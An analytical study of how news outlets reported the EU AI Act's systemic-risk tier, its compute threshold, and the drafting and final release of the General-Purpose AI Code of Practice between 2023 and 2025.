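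Only the BBC's *AI* left out the systemic-risk tier altogether, though the short item explains at some length what ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E do.

Besides the Financial Times, three reports reached the second level. The Irish Times' *EU agrees 'historic' deal with world's first laws to regulate AI*, reprinted from the Guardian, referred in its fifth paragraph to a "potential threat to life" that many people fear from AI. Silicon UK's *EU Agrees AI Rules In 'Historic' Deal*, which relied partly on the Guardian, linked the top tier to risk to health, safety and human rights. Science|Business, which covers European research policy, came closest to an explanation. Its third paragraph said that the most powerful systems would undergo extra testing for "dangerous capabilities", but gave no example.

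The remaining report is *EU lawmakers make AI history*, from GZERO Media, an American outlet that covers world politics. It jokes that people in Brussels "have also seen 'The Terminator'", a film about machines that try to exterminate humanity, and "so" the riskier models must pass regular safety tests. Read literally, the report belongs at the fourth level of the scale, because it gives the fear of runaway machines as the reason for the rule. It is the only one of the sixteen that attributes such a motive to the lawmakers, but a reader could just as well take the joke to mean that the motive was silly.

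One report omits the tier, nine are at the first level, four at the second, one at the third, and one, a joke, at the fourth. The New York Times report would probably join the second group. Satariano's *E.U. Agrees on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Rules* (2023) opens with the risks of automating jobs, spreading misinformation and "endangering national security", and describes the duties for the largest models as transparency requirements. GigaLaw's legal-news item *EU Officials Reach Agreement on Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023) begins with critics who warn of AI's "nearly limitless threat". Both passages convey alarm about AI as a whole without connecting it to the tier.

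The sixteen reports are weighted towards English. Agence Europe's report first appeared in French, and ANSA and Eunews are Italian outlets with English editions, but none of the sixteen comes from a French, German or Spanish daily newspaper. The only German example is *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (Fox, 2023), an opinion article for Table.Media, a publisher of policy newsletters. Fox was an analyst at a Berlin think tank on AI risks, but even he began with the duties and introduced the top models as those with "so-called systemic risks". *Le Monde* and *El País* may have mentioned hazards that these reports left out, since their correspondents had the same press releases but may have talked to different people.

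### How reporters explained the threshold

The computing threshold gave journalists something definite to explain. Four of the December reports tried, with mixed results.

| Report | What the threshold measures | Figure given | Models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | Computing power used in training, as operations per second | 10 trillion trillion | GPT-4, according to experts |
| The Irish Times | "Computer transactions" needed for training, as operations per second | None | GPT-4, according to unnamed sources |
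| Silicon UK | Computing power needed for training | None | GPT-4, citing the Guardian |
| Agence Europe | Amount of calculation in training, then called a computing speed | 10^25 | None named |

Three of the four reports wrongly described the threshold as a speed. It is the total number of calculations in a training run. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would reach 10^25 after about 116 days. Performing 10^25 operations every second would take ten million such computers working at once. No 2023 model could have come near that speed, although two of the three reports named a model that qualified. The abbreviation probably caused the mistake, since "FLOPs" can stand for floating-point operations and "FLOPS" for floating-point operations per second. A note on the deal on Mondaq, a site that republishes notes by law firms, correctly refers to the "total computing power" used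 for training.

Deutsch wrote that the EU would "determine that risk" from the amount of computing, and the Guardian's report calls the models above the threshold the "highest risk category". Both treat computing as a measure of danger without explaining why a longer training run should make a model more dangerous, and that omission matters more than the error. The reasoning is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models could do more damage if misused. Science|Business did report that a scientific panel would update the criteria, which suggests that the threshold is provisional.

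Reporters explained well which companies the threshold caught. Three of the four named GPT-4 as the only model above it, while GZERO placed GPT-4 in the lower tier, which had only transparency duties. Deutsch added that the Commission could designate other models for the upper tier, for example if they had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. She also reported that Carme Artigas, the Spanish minister who had led the governments' side, thought the French company Mistral would probably escape the rules for now because it was still in a research and development phase.

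By Sunday, Hacker (2023), a professor of law and ethics at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), had published *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, which linked the threshold to weapons. He welcomed the duties for the systemic-risk tier but called the threshold of 10^25 too high. To his knowledge, it caught only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others. He wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24, which would bring in GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. In his view, these models were already on the market and already showed systemic risks.

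Hacker answered the economic objection by citing a study by The Future Society, a think tank, which estimated that compliance for models trained with about 10^24 operations would cost roughly 1% of what they cost to develop. He argued that even smaller models could pose significant risks of "cyber malware and biochemical terrorism", so every developer of a foundation model should have to commission or carry out adversarial testing. He also recommended banning free downloads of fairly capable open models, such as those trained with 10^23 operations, because users can easily remove the safety features of a model they hold on their own computers.

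He gave no test results showing that models of that size could help a terrorist, which people who doubted the danger would have asked for. But his argument shows what the threshold was for. If the tier is meant to prevent attacks, a threshold that is too high leaves dangerous models untested. None of the sixteen reports mentions this criticism. Reuters, the Financial Times and Silicon UK all quoted the opposite complaint from Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, an industry association. She said the EU should regulate uses of AI and had abandoned this principle in its "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models".

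The final law did not make journalists' task much easier. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls the Act's definition of systemic risk "somewhat tautological" and describes how hard it was to decide how large a model must be to imply excessive risk.

### Facial recognition and industrial policy

Facial recognition took up much of the space that reports would have needed to explain the tier. Foo and colleagues put biometric surveillance in their first sentence, ahead of ChatGPT. Chan called it the "thorniest topic", Deutsch the "most tricky point", and ANSA called the ban on live identification "the symbol of this battle". The Next Web's standfirst begins with the exception for police. Baccini gave that exception its own section, with a full list of the crimes that would justify it.

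The emphasis in press coverage reflected the course of the negotiations. According to Agence Europe, the two sides settled the rules for foundation models in the first session, which lasted 22 hours, and spent Friday on banned practices and national security. The Parliament had wanted a complete ban on live identification, but the governments prevailed. Reporters therefore had a recent conflict to cover, with a losing side and critics ready to comment. European Digital Rights, Access Now and Amnesty International all condemned the result. The press releases had the same emphasis. The Parliament's release has three sentences on duties for the systemic-risk tier, a list of six banned uses and a list of three purposes for which police may use live identification.

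Much of this coverage mentions terrorism because of the police exceptions. Reuters, AP, the Guardian, Agence Europe, Eunews and Meyer all mentioned terrorist attacks as a ground for scanning faces in public. Only AP's report also included a reason to worry that AI might help an attacker.

The reports covered the dispute over foundation models mostly as a matter of industrial policy. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules, for fear of holding back Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. The reports quote lobbyists on cost and legislators on balance. Apart from AP's unnamed researchers, the only person cited from a group known for its concern with catastrophe was Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute. He appeared in Science|Business, which described the institute as concerned with "potentially extreme risks". Brakel criticised the lack of independent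 auditors and of access for researchers who wanted to test for dangerous capabilities, but Science|Business quoted him directly only on whether the rules would burden European companies.

### The votes of 2024

AP's account of the tier changed when the Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Chan (2024), in *Europe's world-first AI rules get final approval from lawmakers*, again began with the vote and the timetable. Lower down, in the text that Newsday and SecurityWeek printed, he named GPT-4 and Gemini as models with "systemic risks". He wrote that the EU was worried such systems could "cause serious accidents or be misused for far-reaching cyberattacks" and could spread "harmful biases" across many applications.

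This is the fourth level. In December the reporter attributed the worry to researchers, but now he attributed it to the EU and used it to explain the extra scrutiny mentioned in his previous sentence. He wrote both stories for the same agency, so the change more likely reflects a better source than a new style. Eagle News' *What's included in the new EU law on AI*, an explainer from a Philippine outlet, gives the same three examples in the same order: serious accidents, far-reaching cyberattacks and harmful biases. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so both stories probably drew on an official text.

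The official reason was narrower than the researchers' warning. The passage in Chan's March story doesn't mention loss of control or biological weapons, although the final wording of recital 110 includes the latter. AP reported in December that some scientists feared bioweapons, and in March that the EU feared hackers and accidents. Neither passage attributes the full catastrophic-risk rationale to the EU.

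Other explanations were more general. Meyer (2024), in *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*, told *Fortune* readers that developers of an "extremely powerful" model would need heavy testing and strict security to make sure it "doesn't do bad things". This is a plain statement of the second level. Meyer also updated the list of models, naming GPT-4 and Gemini as the two that might already exceed the threshold.

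Other stories opened with different parts of the law. Tech Brew's *The EU just passed one of the world's strongest AI laws* (2024) begins with its effects on "everything from facial recognition to chatbots". *EU Parliament adopts 'pioneering' rules on AI*, from the French news agency AFP, leads with higher-risk uses and stricter transparency for the most powerful models. The picture caption in *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024), from Germany's international broadcaster DW, is about the ban on tools with an "unacceptable risk".

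The Act was old news by the time the governments approved it on 21 May 2024. Foo (2024), in *EU countries back landmark artificial intelligence rules*, covered the vote for Reuters in three short paragraphs. She named misinformation, fake news and the use of copyrighted material as concerns, but did not mention the systemic-risk tier.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The tally includes no reports from that day, when journalists had little new to write about the systemic-risk tier, whose duties were still a year away.

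## Reports on the scientists who drafted the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

The Code of Practice had not been written when the Act entered into force in August 2024. On 30 September the Commission named the thirteen experts who would write it, and by the following March had published three drafts. Several of the experts had worked on the dangers that the systemic-risk tier was meant to address. One, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was among the best-known people warning that AI could cause a catastrophe.

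The reports in the tally introduced Bengio as a founder of his field but did not say what he feared, which could have explained the systemic-risk tier simply. When a dispute broke out in March 2025 over which risks companies would have to assess, journalists covered it as a story about democracy, lobbying and Donald Trump.

### The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs

Work on the Code began with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, campaign groups, universities and other organisations. The chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups had to turn the participants' comments into a text. The first group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with risk. The names and roles below come from the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the last column gives any link to AI safety mentioned in its biographies.

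| Working group | Name | Role | Link to AI safety in the biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (Spain) | Co-chair, transparency | Advisory panel of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
| 1 | Alexander Peukert (Germany) | Co-chair, copyright | None |
| 1 | Rishi Bommasani (US) | Vice-chair, transparency | None |
| 1 | Céline Castets-Renard (France) | Vice-chair, copyright | None |
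| 2. Identifying and assessing risk | Matthias Samwald (Austria) | Chair | Research on keeping AI systems "safe and reliable" |
| 2 | Marta Ziosi (Italy) | Vice-chair | Standards for the most advanced AI |
| 2 | Alexander Zacherl (Germany) | Vice-chair | Helped to build the UK AI Safety Institute's team for testing autonomous systems |
| 3. Technical reduction of risk | Yoshua Bengio (Canada) | Chair | None |
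| 3 | Daniel Privitera (Italy and Germany) | Vice-chair | Lead writer of the International Scientific Report |
| 3 | Nitarshan Rajkumar (Canada) | Vice-chair | Co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute |
| 4. Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake (Netherlands) | Chair | None |
| 4 | Markus Anderljung (Sweden) | Vice-chair | Research on "responsible cutting-edge development" |
| 4 | Anka Reuel (Germany) | Vice-chair | Research on technical AI governance |

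None of the biographies mentions weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control or catastrophe. The omission is most surprising in Bengio's entry, which lists his Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and his posts at research institutes in Montreal. He had chaired the International Scientific Report, a survey of AI's dangers that more than 30 governments and international bodies supported. In 2023 he signed a public statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to have the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. He had also supported SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic harm that the state's governor vetoed the day before the Commission's announcement.

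Privitera and Anderljung also belong among the drafters known for work on extreme risks. Privitera led the writing of the same international report, which covers biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control alongside bias and jobs. Anderljung led a 2023 paper on regulating AI models whose abilities could threaten public safety. Zacherl and Rajkumar probably belong with them, because the institute they helped to build tests models for dangerous capabilities. The evidence for Samwald is thinner, because his biography mostly covers medicine and scientific research, although he later became the first-named author of the Safety and Security chapter.

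### How reporters introduced them

Reuters and Euronews, the European broadcaster, each named three of the thirteen experts on the day of the announcement. Coulter (2024), in *EU picks experts to steer AI compliance rules*, wrote for Reuters that the experts would decide how strictly companies had to comply with the new law. Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* for Euronews, focused on the timetable and lawmakers' questions about the selection. Digital Watch, an online digest of digital-policy news, published a shorter item, *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

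| Report | People named, in order | Position | Description of Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulter, for Reuters | Bengio, Rajkumar, Schaake | Third paragraph | "AI godfather" |
| Kroet, for Euronews | Bommasani, Schaake, Bengio | Fifth paragraph | Known for deep learning, winner of the Turing Award |
| Digital Watch | Bengio | Near the top | "Renowned AI expert" |

Neither Coulter nor Kroet mentioned Bengio's views on extreme risk. Kroet's description follows his official biography almost word for word, so she probably left out his warnings because the Commission had. Coulter's word "godfather" credits him with helping to create modern AI. Some readers would have remembered it from 2023 stories about his fellow prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google and began to warn about the technology, and for them it may have hinted at danger.

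Coulter and Kroet also passed over Samwald, whose group had to work out which risks companies should assess. Readers interested in weapons or loss of control would have wanted to know about him more than about anyone else on the list except Bengio. But Schaake had sat in the European Parliament for ten years and Rajkumar had advised a British minister, so political journalists would have recognised them more easily than Samwald, a professor at the Medical University of Vienna.

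The rest of Coulter's report focused on copyright. All four paragraphs of background were about the material companies use to train their models and whether the Code would force them to disclose it. He mentioned "risk mitigation" as a subject for the working groups but did not mention the systemic-risk tier. Kroet included "systemic risk taxonomy" in a list of topics without explaining it, which puts her story at the first level of mention.

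Specialist coverage treated the appointments as a matter of procedure and influence. Before the names came out, Euronews (2024) published an opinion article whose writers called the future chairs the "de facto pen holders" and wanted the Commission to choose them for expertise and independence. MLex, a news service for companies and lawyers who follow regulation, reported that three members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had questioned the selection. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, added that a change of leadership at the Commission might have disrupted the process. His report on the day the chairs were named, *Leaders on EU's AI code of practice named as work kicks off* (2024), opens with the timetable and the companies that would rely on the Code.

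The tally has no report of the appointments from a national newspaper, or from Politico or Euractiv. Those two outlets follow Brussels closely, so people who work in EU policy may have learned more about the drafters than these stories report. The closest thing to local coverage in Spain is a press release from Oliver's own research institute. ELLIS Alicante (2024) celebrated her doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, her independence and her work on "human-centered" AI. The release lists systemic risk among the groups' subjects but names no hazard, and it leaves out her place on the advisory panel of the international safety report. Her half of the first group dealt with transparency, so a Spanish journalist who rewrote the release would have had little reason to bring up weapons.

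Several drafters could also reach the public directly. Schaake wrote a column for the Financial Times. ELLIS Alicante's *Memoria Actividad 2024*, the institute's annual report, counts more than 90 media appearances that year and three articles written for El País and Euractiv. These figures show that Oliver's institute had good access to the press, but they don't measure how often the Code came up. The tally excludes opinion pieces and interviews of this kind, because an expert's explanation of a danger in her own column is little evidence of what reporters chose to pass on.

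### The drafts and the complaints about them

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* opens with a joint statement by all the chairs and vice-chairs, which gave journalists words from Bengio and his colleagues to quote. The statement is mainly about procedure, however, including a deadline of 28 November for comments. When the drafters presented *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they again called it a work in progress and stressed how little time they had had. They had spent it mostly on clarifications, missing details and "proportionality", which included fitting the demands to the size of the company.

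The second draft dates from 19 December and the third from 11 March 2025. By the third draft, the safety part had grown to make up most of the document. According to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 16 commitments applied only to models in the systemic-risk tier and two applied to all general-purpose models. In the introduction to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters admitted that it still lacked the clarity they expected in the final version. They had also dropped the numerical performance indicators and told companies not to expect any in the finished Code.

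The tally contains no report that simply announces one of these drafts. Its stories from this period are about objections to them, which probably makes the coverage look more critical, and less focused on the contents, than it was. One concerns the second draft. On 17 February Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had been one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, briefed a committee of MEPs. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice* reported his "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and whether companies that build on a model would have access to it. It called Benifei co-chair of "the working group on the issue", meaning a group in the Parliament, but a reader could easily have taken him for one of the drafters.

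Publishers, film producers, record companies and journalists' unions attacked the third draft over copyright. Fortune (2025) quoted their statement that no code would be better than this one. At the same time, human-rights groups and the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected to a change in the list of systemic risks.

### Which risks became optional

Meyer (2025) gives the clearest news account of the change in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, comparing how the three drafts treated disinformation and discrimination.

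| Draft | Disinformation and threats to elections | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |
| December 2024 | Systemic risk, under the heading of large-scale manipulation | Systemic risk |
| March 2025 | Risks to democratic processes listed for "potential consideration" | Listed for "potential consideration" |

The official summary of the third draft described the risks in the last row as additional ones that companies "may choose to assess". The draft therefore had a compulsory list and an optional one. The final Code kept this division, with its four specified risks on the compulsory list.

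Eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to protest that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). They said negotiators had never intended this, and called the reinterpretation of the law "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty.

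They argue that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Once a model is in the tier, they say, its developer must assess every systemic risk it may pose, and the drafters may not add a test of how severe each risk is. They also argue that a code of practice cannot narrow what the legislators agreed, because EU case law reserves the essential rules on a subject to the legislature.

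The first step is strong, since the words are in Article 3(65), and recital 110 lists bias and disinformation in the same sentence as biological weapons. But the letter does not quote the definition's opening condition, that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much smaller models can also discriminate, so the drafters could have argued that discrimination is a serious harm but not one specific to this tier. Benifei and his co-signatories partly answered this objection by accusing the drafters of confusing which models enter the tier with which risks their developers must then assess. Reasonable lawyers could still disagree about the condition in the definition.

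The letter's signatories also quoted recital 110 in a footnote to show how broad the law is, but they replaced the part on weapons, cyber offence and loss of control with dots. They had an innocent reason to leave it out, because nobody disputed that companies had to assess those hazards. Yet a journalist who relied on the letter to explain systemic risk would have learned only about accidents, disinformation and discrimination.

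### Who wrote the letter, and when

Press accounts of the letter differ on small points. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'*, reported on the morning of Tuesday 25 March that the lawmakers had sent it that day. Meyer and Eunews' *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025) gave the same date. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributed the letter to seven MEPs and dated it to the end of the previous week, perhaps because a copy was already circulating. Seven of the eight signatories had negotiated for the Parliament, but two, Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov, had since left it. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had negotiated for the governments. Agence Europe also called the third draft the "final version", although the drafters planned another.

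### The drafters' reply

Meyer was the only reporter in the tally to print a reply from a drafter. Schaake told him on 27 March that the letter had strong wording about the law's scope (*Fortune* printed "working"). She noted its suggestions for better language and said the drafters looked forward to further talks with everyone involved. She did not defend or explain the change. A Commission spokesperson told Meyer only that the Commission would answer the letter in due course and wait for the final draft before taking a position. Benifei had met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and expected them to improve the text.

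The drafters gave no reason in public, so journalists relied on the critics for one. Meyer put Trump in his headline and asked Benifei about pressure from Washington. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) attributed the charge of bias to the MEPs. Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules*, which relayed a Financial Times report, described officials in Brussels debating whether to ease companies' obligations. In Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025), the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, one of the signatories, criticised what the outlet called the Commission's "change of heart". The thirteen experts who had been drafting the code since September hardly appear in this coverage.

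Meta lobbied against the Code's second draft, calling it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to *Coded for Privileged Access* by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate influence in Brussels. On 30 April, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the group and the German organisation LobbyControl claimed technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting. She also mentioned a letter in which the US government's mission to the EU objected to the Code.

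The drafters' backgrounds, as well as lobbying, may explain the list's focus. Several had built their careers on studying the most extreme hazards and may have thought that a compulsory list should start there. Both explanations could be true. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already tested for weapons and cyber offence under their own policies, so a list that concentrated on those hazards would have required relatively little extra work from them. None of the reporters whose stories are in the tally seems to have asked Bengio or Samwald about this, though they could have answered.

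### Campaigners and Reporters Without Borders

Campaign groups made a complaint similar to the legislators' but added other harms. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they told Virkkunen that the third draft had also downgraded child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. They acknowledged the co-chairs' efforts and directed their criticism at the text. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video, recalled in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* the objections to the third draft's retreat from outside testing as the default. That complaint did bear on catastrophic risk, because independent testers matter as much for a model that could help to make a virus as for one that produces false images.

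Reporters Without Borders (RSF), the press-freedom organisation, went further and left the process on 2 April. Eunews reported that its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, told the press the Code lacked "a single concrete provision" against the "proven dangers" that AI poses to reliable information. The word "proven" suggests a contrast with hypothetical dangers, and Bruttin may have been thinking of the hazards on the compulsory list, but Eunews did not discuss this. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* listed RSF's concerns as deepfakes, mass disinformation and the industry's influence. The English version of the Eunews story says RSF called the draft "largely sufficient", which is almost certainly a mistranslation of the opposite.

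### Whether the dispute brought weapons into the news

A reporter who explains that some risks have become optional can easily say which ones remain compulsory. One sentence would have been enough to say that companies would still have to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not whether it discriminated on a large scale. That sentence would have reached the fourth level of mention and made the critics' complaint easier to understand.

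Neither Meyer nor Eunews included it, although both discussed the list of risks at some length. Meyer quoted the Act's definition and explained adversarial testing as trying to get a model "to do bad things", which puts his article at the second level. Eunews described the Code as covering risks to freedom of information, democracy and fundamental rights, as though these were the only systemic risks. It did not mention that the drafters were also worried about pandemics or AI escaping human control.

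Other outlets explained the disputed provisions through the same harms. PYMNTS's *EU lawmakers warn against weakening AI regulations* said the provisions were meant to prevent misleading content and election interference. Dutch News, citing the newspaper de Volkskrant, reported that companies would no longer have to test for discriminatory or racist content. These were fair accounts of what the critics feared losing. They also made the term "systemic risk" more familiar, but led readers to associate it with elections and racism.

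The dispute therefore did little or nothing to draw public attention to weapons and loss of control. The critics had no interest in raising hazards that the draft already covered, the drafters did not publicly explain their priorities, and Trump and the technology companies gave journalists a conflict they could report without technical explanation.

The critics wanted the old list restored, but the finished Code left assessing the risk of discrimination optional. Benifei and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara nevertheless welcomed the Code in July as a "compromise", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. WITNESS called it more balanced than the earlier drafts but still thought it put companies' interests before fundamental rights.

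## Reports of the final Code and its Safety and Security chapter, July and August 2025

The European Commission published the final Code on Thursday 10 July 2025, and this time its press release used weapons and loss of control to explain systemic risk. Reuters, AP and AFP left that explanation out. Readers were more likely to find it in the New York Times, in an item for small investors or on a website for technology lawyers.

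### What the Commission told reporters

The European Commission published two texts that day, a short announcement on its digital-policy website and a longer press release. It named no hazard in the announcement and referred readers to the press release.

A writer for Stocktwits, a social network for investors, quoted the key sentence of the Commission's longer text in Asianet Newsable's *EU releases AI code as Alphabet, OpenAI review participation*. According to that sentence, a systemic risk may concern people's fundamental rights or safety, and the examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and a model that escapes human control. The Commission added that the Act requires companies to assess and reduce these risks, so a reporter who copied the passage would have reached the fourth level of mention without further research.

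The passage omits cyber offence and manipulation, two of the four risks that the chapter makes it compulsory to assess. It also puts fundamental rights first, although the drafters had made assessing them optional. The European Commission was plainer on a page about the Act's scope, as it stood in April 2026, where it wrote that powerful models could enable attacks with weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks, or could "escape human control".

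Most reporters probably had the longer press release. Reuters and AP both quoted Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, whose remarks do not appear in the short announcement. AFP may be an exception, because its one quotation from the Commission, about less paperwork and more legal certainty for companies that sign, matches a sentence in the short announcement word for word.

### Reuters, AP and AFP

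In *EU unveils AI code of practice for companies*, Foo of Reuters mentioned systemic risks in her first sentence, after copyright. Further down, she wrote that companies would tackle these risks by setting up a framework to "identify and analyse such risks", which is circular. She named ChatGPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude as the models that the safety chapter targets but did not explain why anyone worried about them.

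Other versions of her story contain no more detail. The short first version, which the insurance publication Claims Journal printed as Chee (2025), *EU Code of Practice to Help Form AI Rules*, mentions "safety and security" but not "systemic risk". Reuters' Japanese edition, Foo (2025), *EU、域内企業向けにAI規制法順守の行動指針案を公表*, keeps the circular sentence and spells the English term phonetically.

AP's *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply* (2025), which the Atlanta Journal-Constitution and other newspapers carried, did not use the term either. It lists the "safety and security of the most advanced AI systems" last among the Code's three areas and contains nothing else about the chapter. It counts as the first level only because that phrase works as a label for the tier. A later paragraph explains that the Act treats uses of AI according to their risk and bans some of them, so a reader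 who wondered what the danger was would have thought of the banned uses, which another part of the law covers.

Three of the ten paragraphs cover resistance to the Act. AP reported that Meta had called the rules unworkable, that US vice-president JD Vance had criticised "excessive regulation" in February, and that more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year delay.

AP's omission is the most telling, because its reports of December 2023 and March 2024 had both named cyberattacks, and the first had also named bioweapons. By July 2025 the Commission was talking about chemical and biological weapons, but AP's report was vaguer than its earlier ones. Better official material was not enough to get the hazards into a story. The news was now about delay, and the explanation of the rules was easy to cut from a ten-paragraph report.

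AFP's report omitted the safety chapter. The Vietnamese newspaper Tuoi Tre News republished it as *EU unveils recommendations to rein in powerful AI models* (2025). Despite the headline, the only measure it describes from the Code is the exclusion of known piracy websites from training data. Seven of its sixteen paragraphs deal with lobbying or calls for delay. The only harm it mentions is antisemitic comments made that week by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

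### Who printed the hazards

Adam Satariano's New York Times report, *European Union Unveils Rules for Powerful A.I. Systems* (2025), reached at least the second level in its opening. He wrote that makers of the most powerful systems would have to improve transparency, limit copyright violations and "protect public safety". He seems to have reached a higher level later in the article. Slashdot's *New EU Regulations Require Transparency, Copyright Protection From Powerful AI Systems* (2025), a summary on a technology forum, starts with nearly the same sentence and cites the newspaper. According to the summary, companies must carry out risk assessments "to prevent misuse for creating biological weapons". That wording belongs at the fourth level and very probably came from Satariano.

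A second digest of the same report, ETCentric's *EU Releases AI Practices Code to Help with Legal Compliance*, leaves out the mention of weapons. Written for people in entertainment technology, it quotes the New York Times on the timetable and Bloomberg on the backlash from Meta and Alphabet. It lists "public safety" as one of the Code's three sections but does not explain it. Both digests are short, and their editors picked different sentences.

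The Stocktwits item on Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, gave loss of control more prominence than any other report did. Its opening summary says that the Act requires companies to consider "what happens if control of an AI model is lost". The item then reports that small investors had become less pessimistic about Alphabet's shares, and mentions weapons only later, in the body, in a sentence quoted from the Commission.

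*EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*, from the payments-industry publication PYMNTS, referred in its second paragraph to models that "help fraudsters develop chemical and biological weapons". The Commission had not mentioned fraudsters; PYMNTS presumably added them because it often writes about them. The sentence still identifies systemic-risk models by a hazard, so it belongs at the fourth level.

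In March, PYMNTS drew on a letter from angry legislators and explained the disputed rules through misleading content and election interference. In July, it drew on the Commission's press release and explained them through weapons. The law had not changed in between. The most likely reason for the difference is that the writers took their examples from whatever document they had that day.

What these reports left out points the same way. The Stocktwits item and PYMNTS both omitted cyber offence, as the press release had.

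### The specialist and legal press

One might expect legal and technical publications to name the hazards more often, since they have more space and readers who need detail. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), from SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, does name them. It follows the Commission's sentence almost word for word, including the weapons and loss of control, and then describes the chapter as suggested practice for managing such risks. But because SCL was reproducing the press release, the item shows careful copying more than specialist knowledge.

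Andrews wrote a much longer report, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. It named no hazard, although she quoted the chapter's sentence about interpreting the rules by their purpose. She reported that companies would have to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tiers, describe which risks they would accept, and record their security measures.

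Andrews devoted the rest of her article to the politics. She reported that a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, objected to last-minute changes that they said had weakened risk assessment and public transparency. They also complained that most companies had reportedly seen the full final draft while the Parliament had not been consulted. She also quoted Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, who said the safety measures had been streamlined but the handling of copyright complaints had become worse. His remark helps explain why so many stories left out weapons, since industry's loudest specific complaint was about copyright and reporters looking for conflict covered that.

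| Report of the final Code | Closest wording to a hazard | Level of mention |
|---|---|---|
| AFP, in Tuoi Tre News | "Rein in" the most advanced models | Tier omitted |
| AP | "Safety and security" | Term only |
| Foo, for Reuters | "Systemic risks" | Term only |
| Andrews | "Systemic risks", with detailed duties | Term only |
| ETCentric | "Public safety", as a section's name | Term only |
| Satariano, as summarised by Slashdot | Misuse to create biological weapons | Hazard as reason |
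| Stocktwits, in Asianet Newsable | Chemical or biological weapons, loss of control | Hazard as reason |
| PYMNTS | Chemical and biological weapons | Hazard as reason |
| SCL | Chemical or biological weapons, loss of control | Hazard as reason |

The division does not separate general outlets from specialist ones, since SCL and PYMNTS are on one side and Andrews and ETCentric on the other, and all four write for professional readers. The New York Times, a general newspaper, probably reached the top level. The table has no report from Politico, Euronews, the Financial Times or the German news agency dpa, and none from a French, German, Italian or Spanish daily, so it gives little indication of what most people in the EU read that week.

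Organisations that study AI risk did name all four compulsory risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists them and presents the requirement to consider them as an advance on what companies already did. Georgetown's CSET also listed them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* took the developer's side of the subject, arguing that the Act told companies to reduce systemic risks without telling them how, and that the Code was meant to remove the doubt. These publications mostly reach readers who already know about catastrophic AI risk.

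Law firms varied in what they emphasized. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* opens with the Code's legal status and the delay in its publication. The Australian firm Gilbert + Tobin listed weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and manipulation as risks. It also reported the drafters' reason for moving fundamental rights off the compulsory list, which news stories about the March dispute had missed. The drafters had argued that other companies build on a general-purpose model in ways its developer cannot know about, so those companies should answer for the effects on rights.

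The Brussels news service Agence Europe headlined its report *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. The report began with the missed deadline and the legal certainty that companies had been waiting for.

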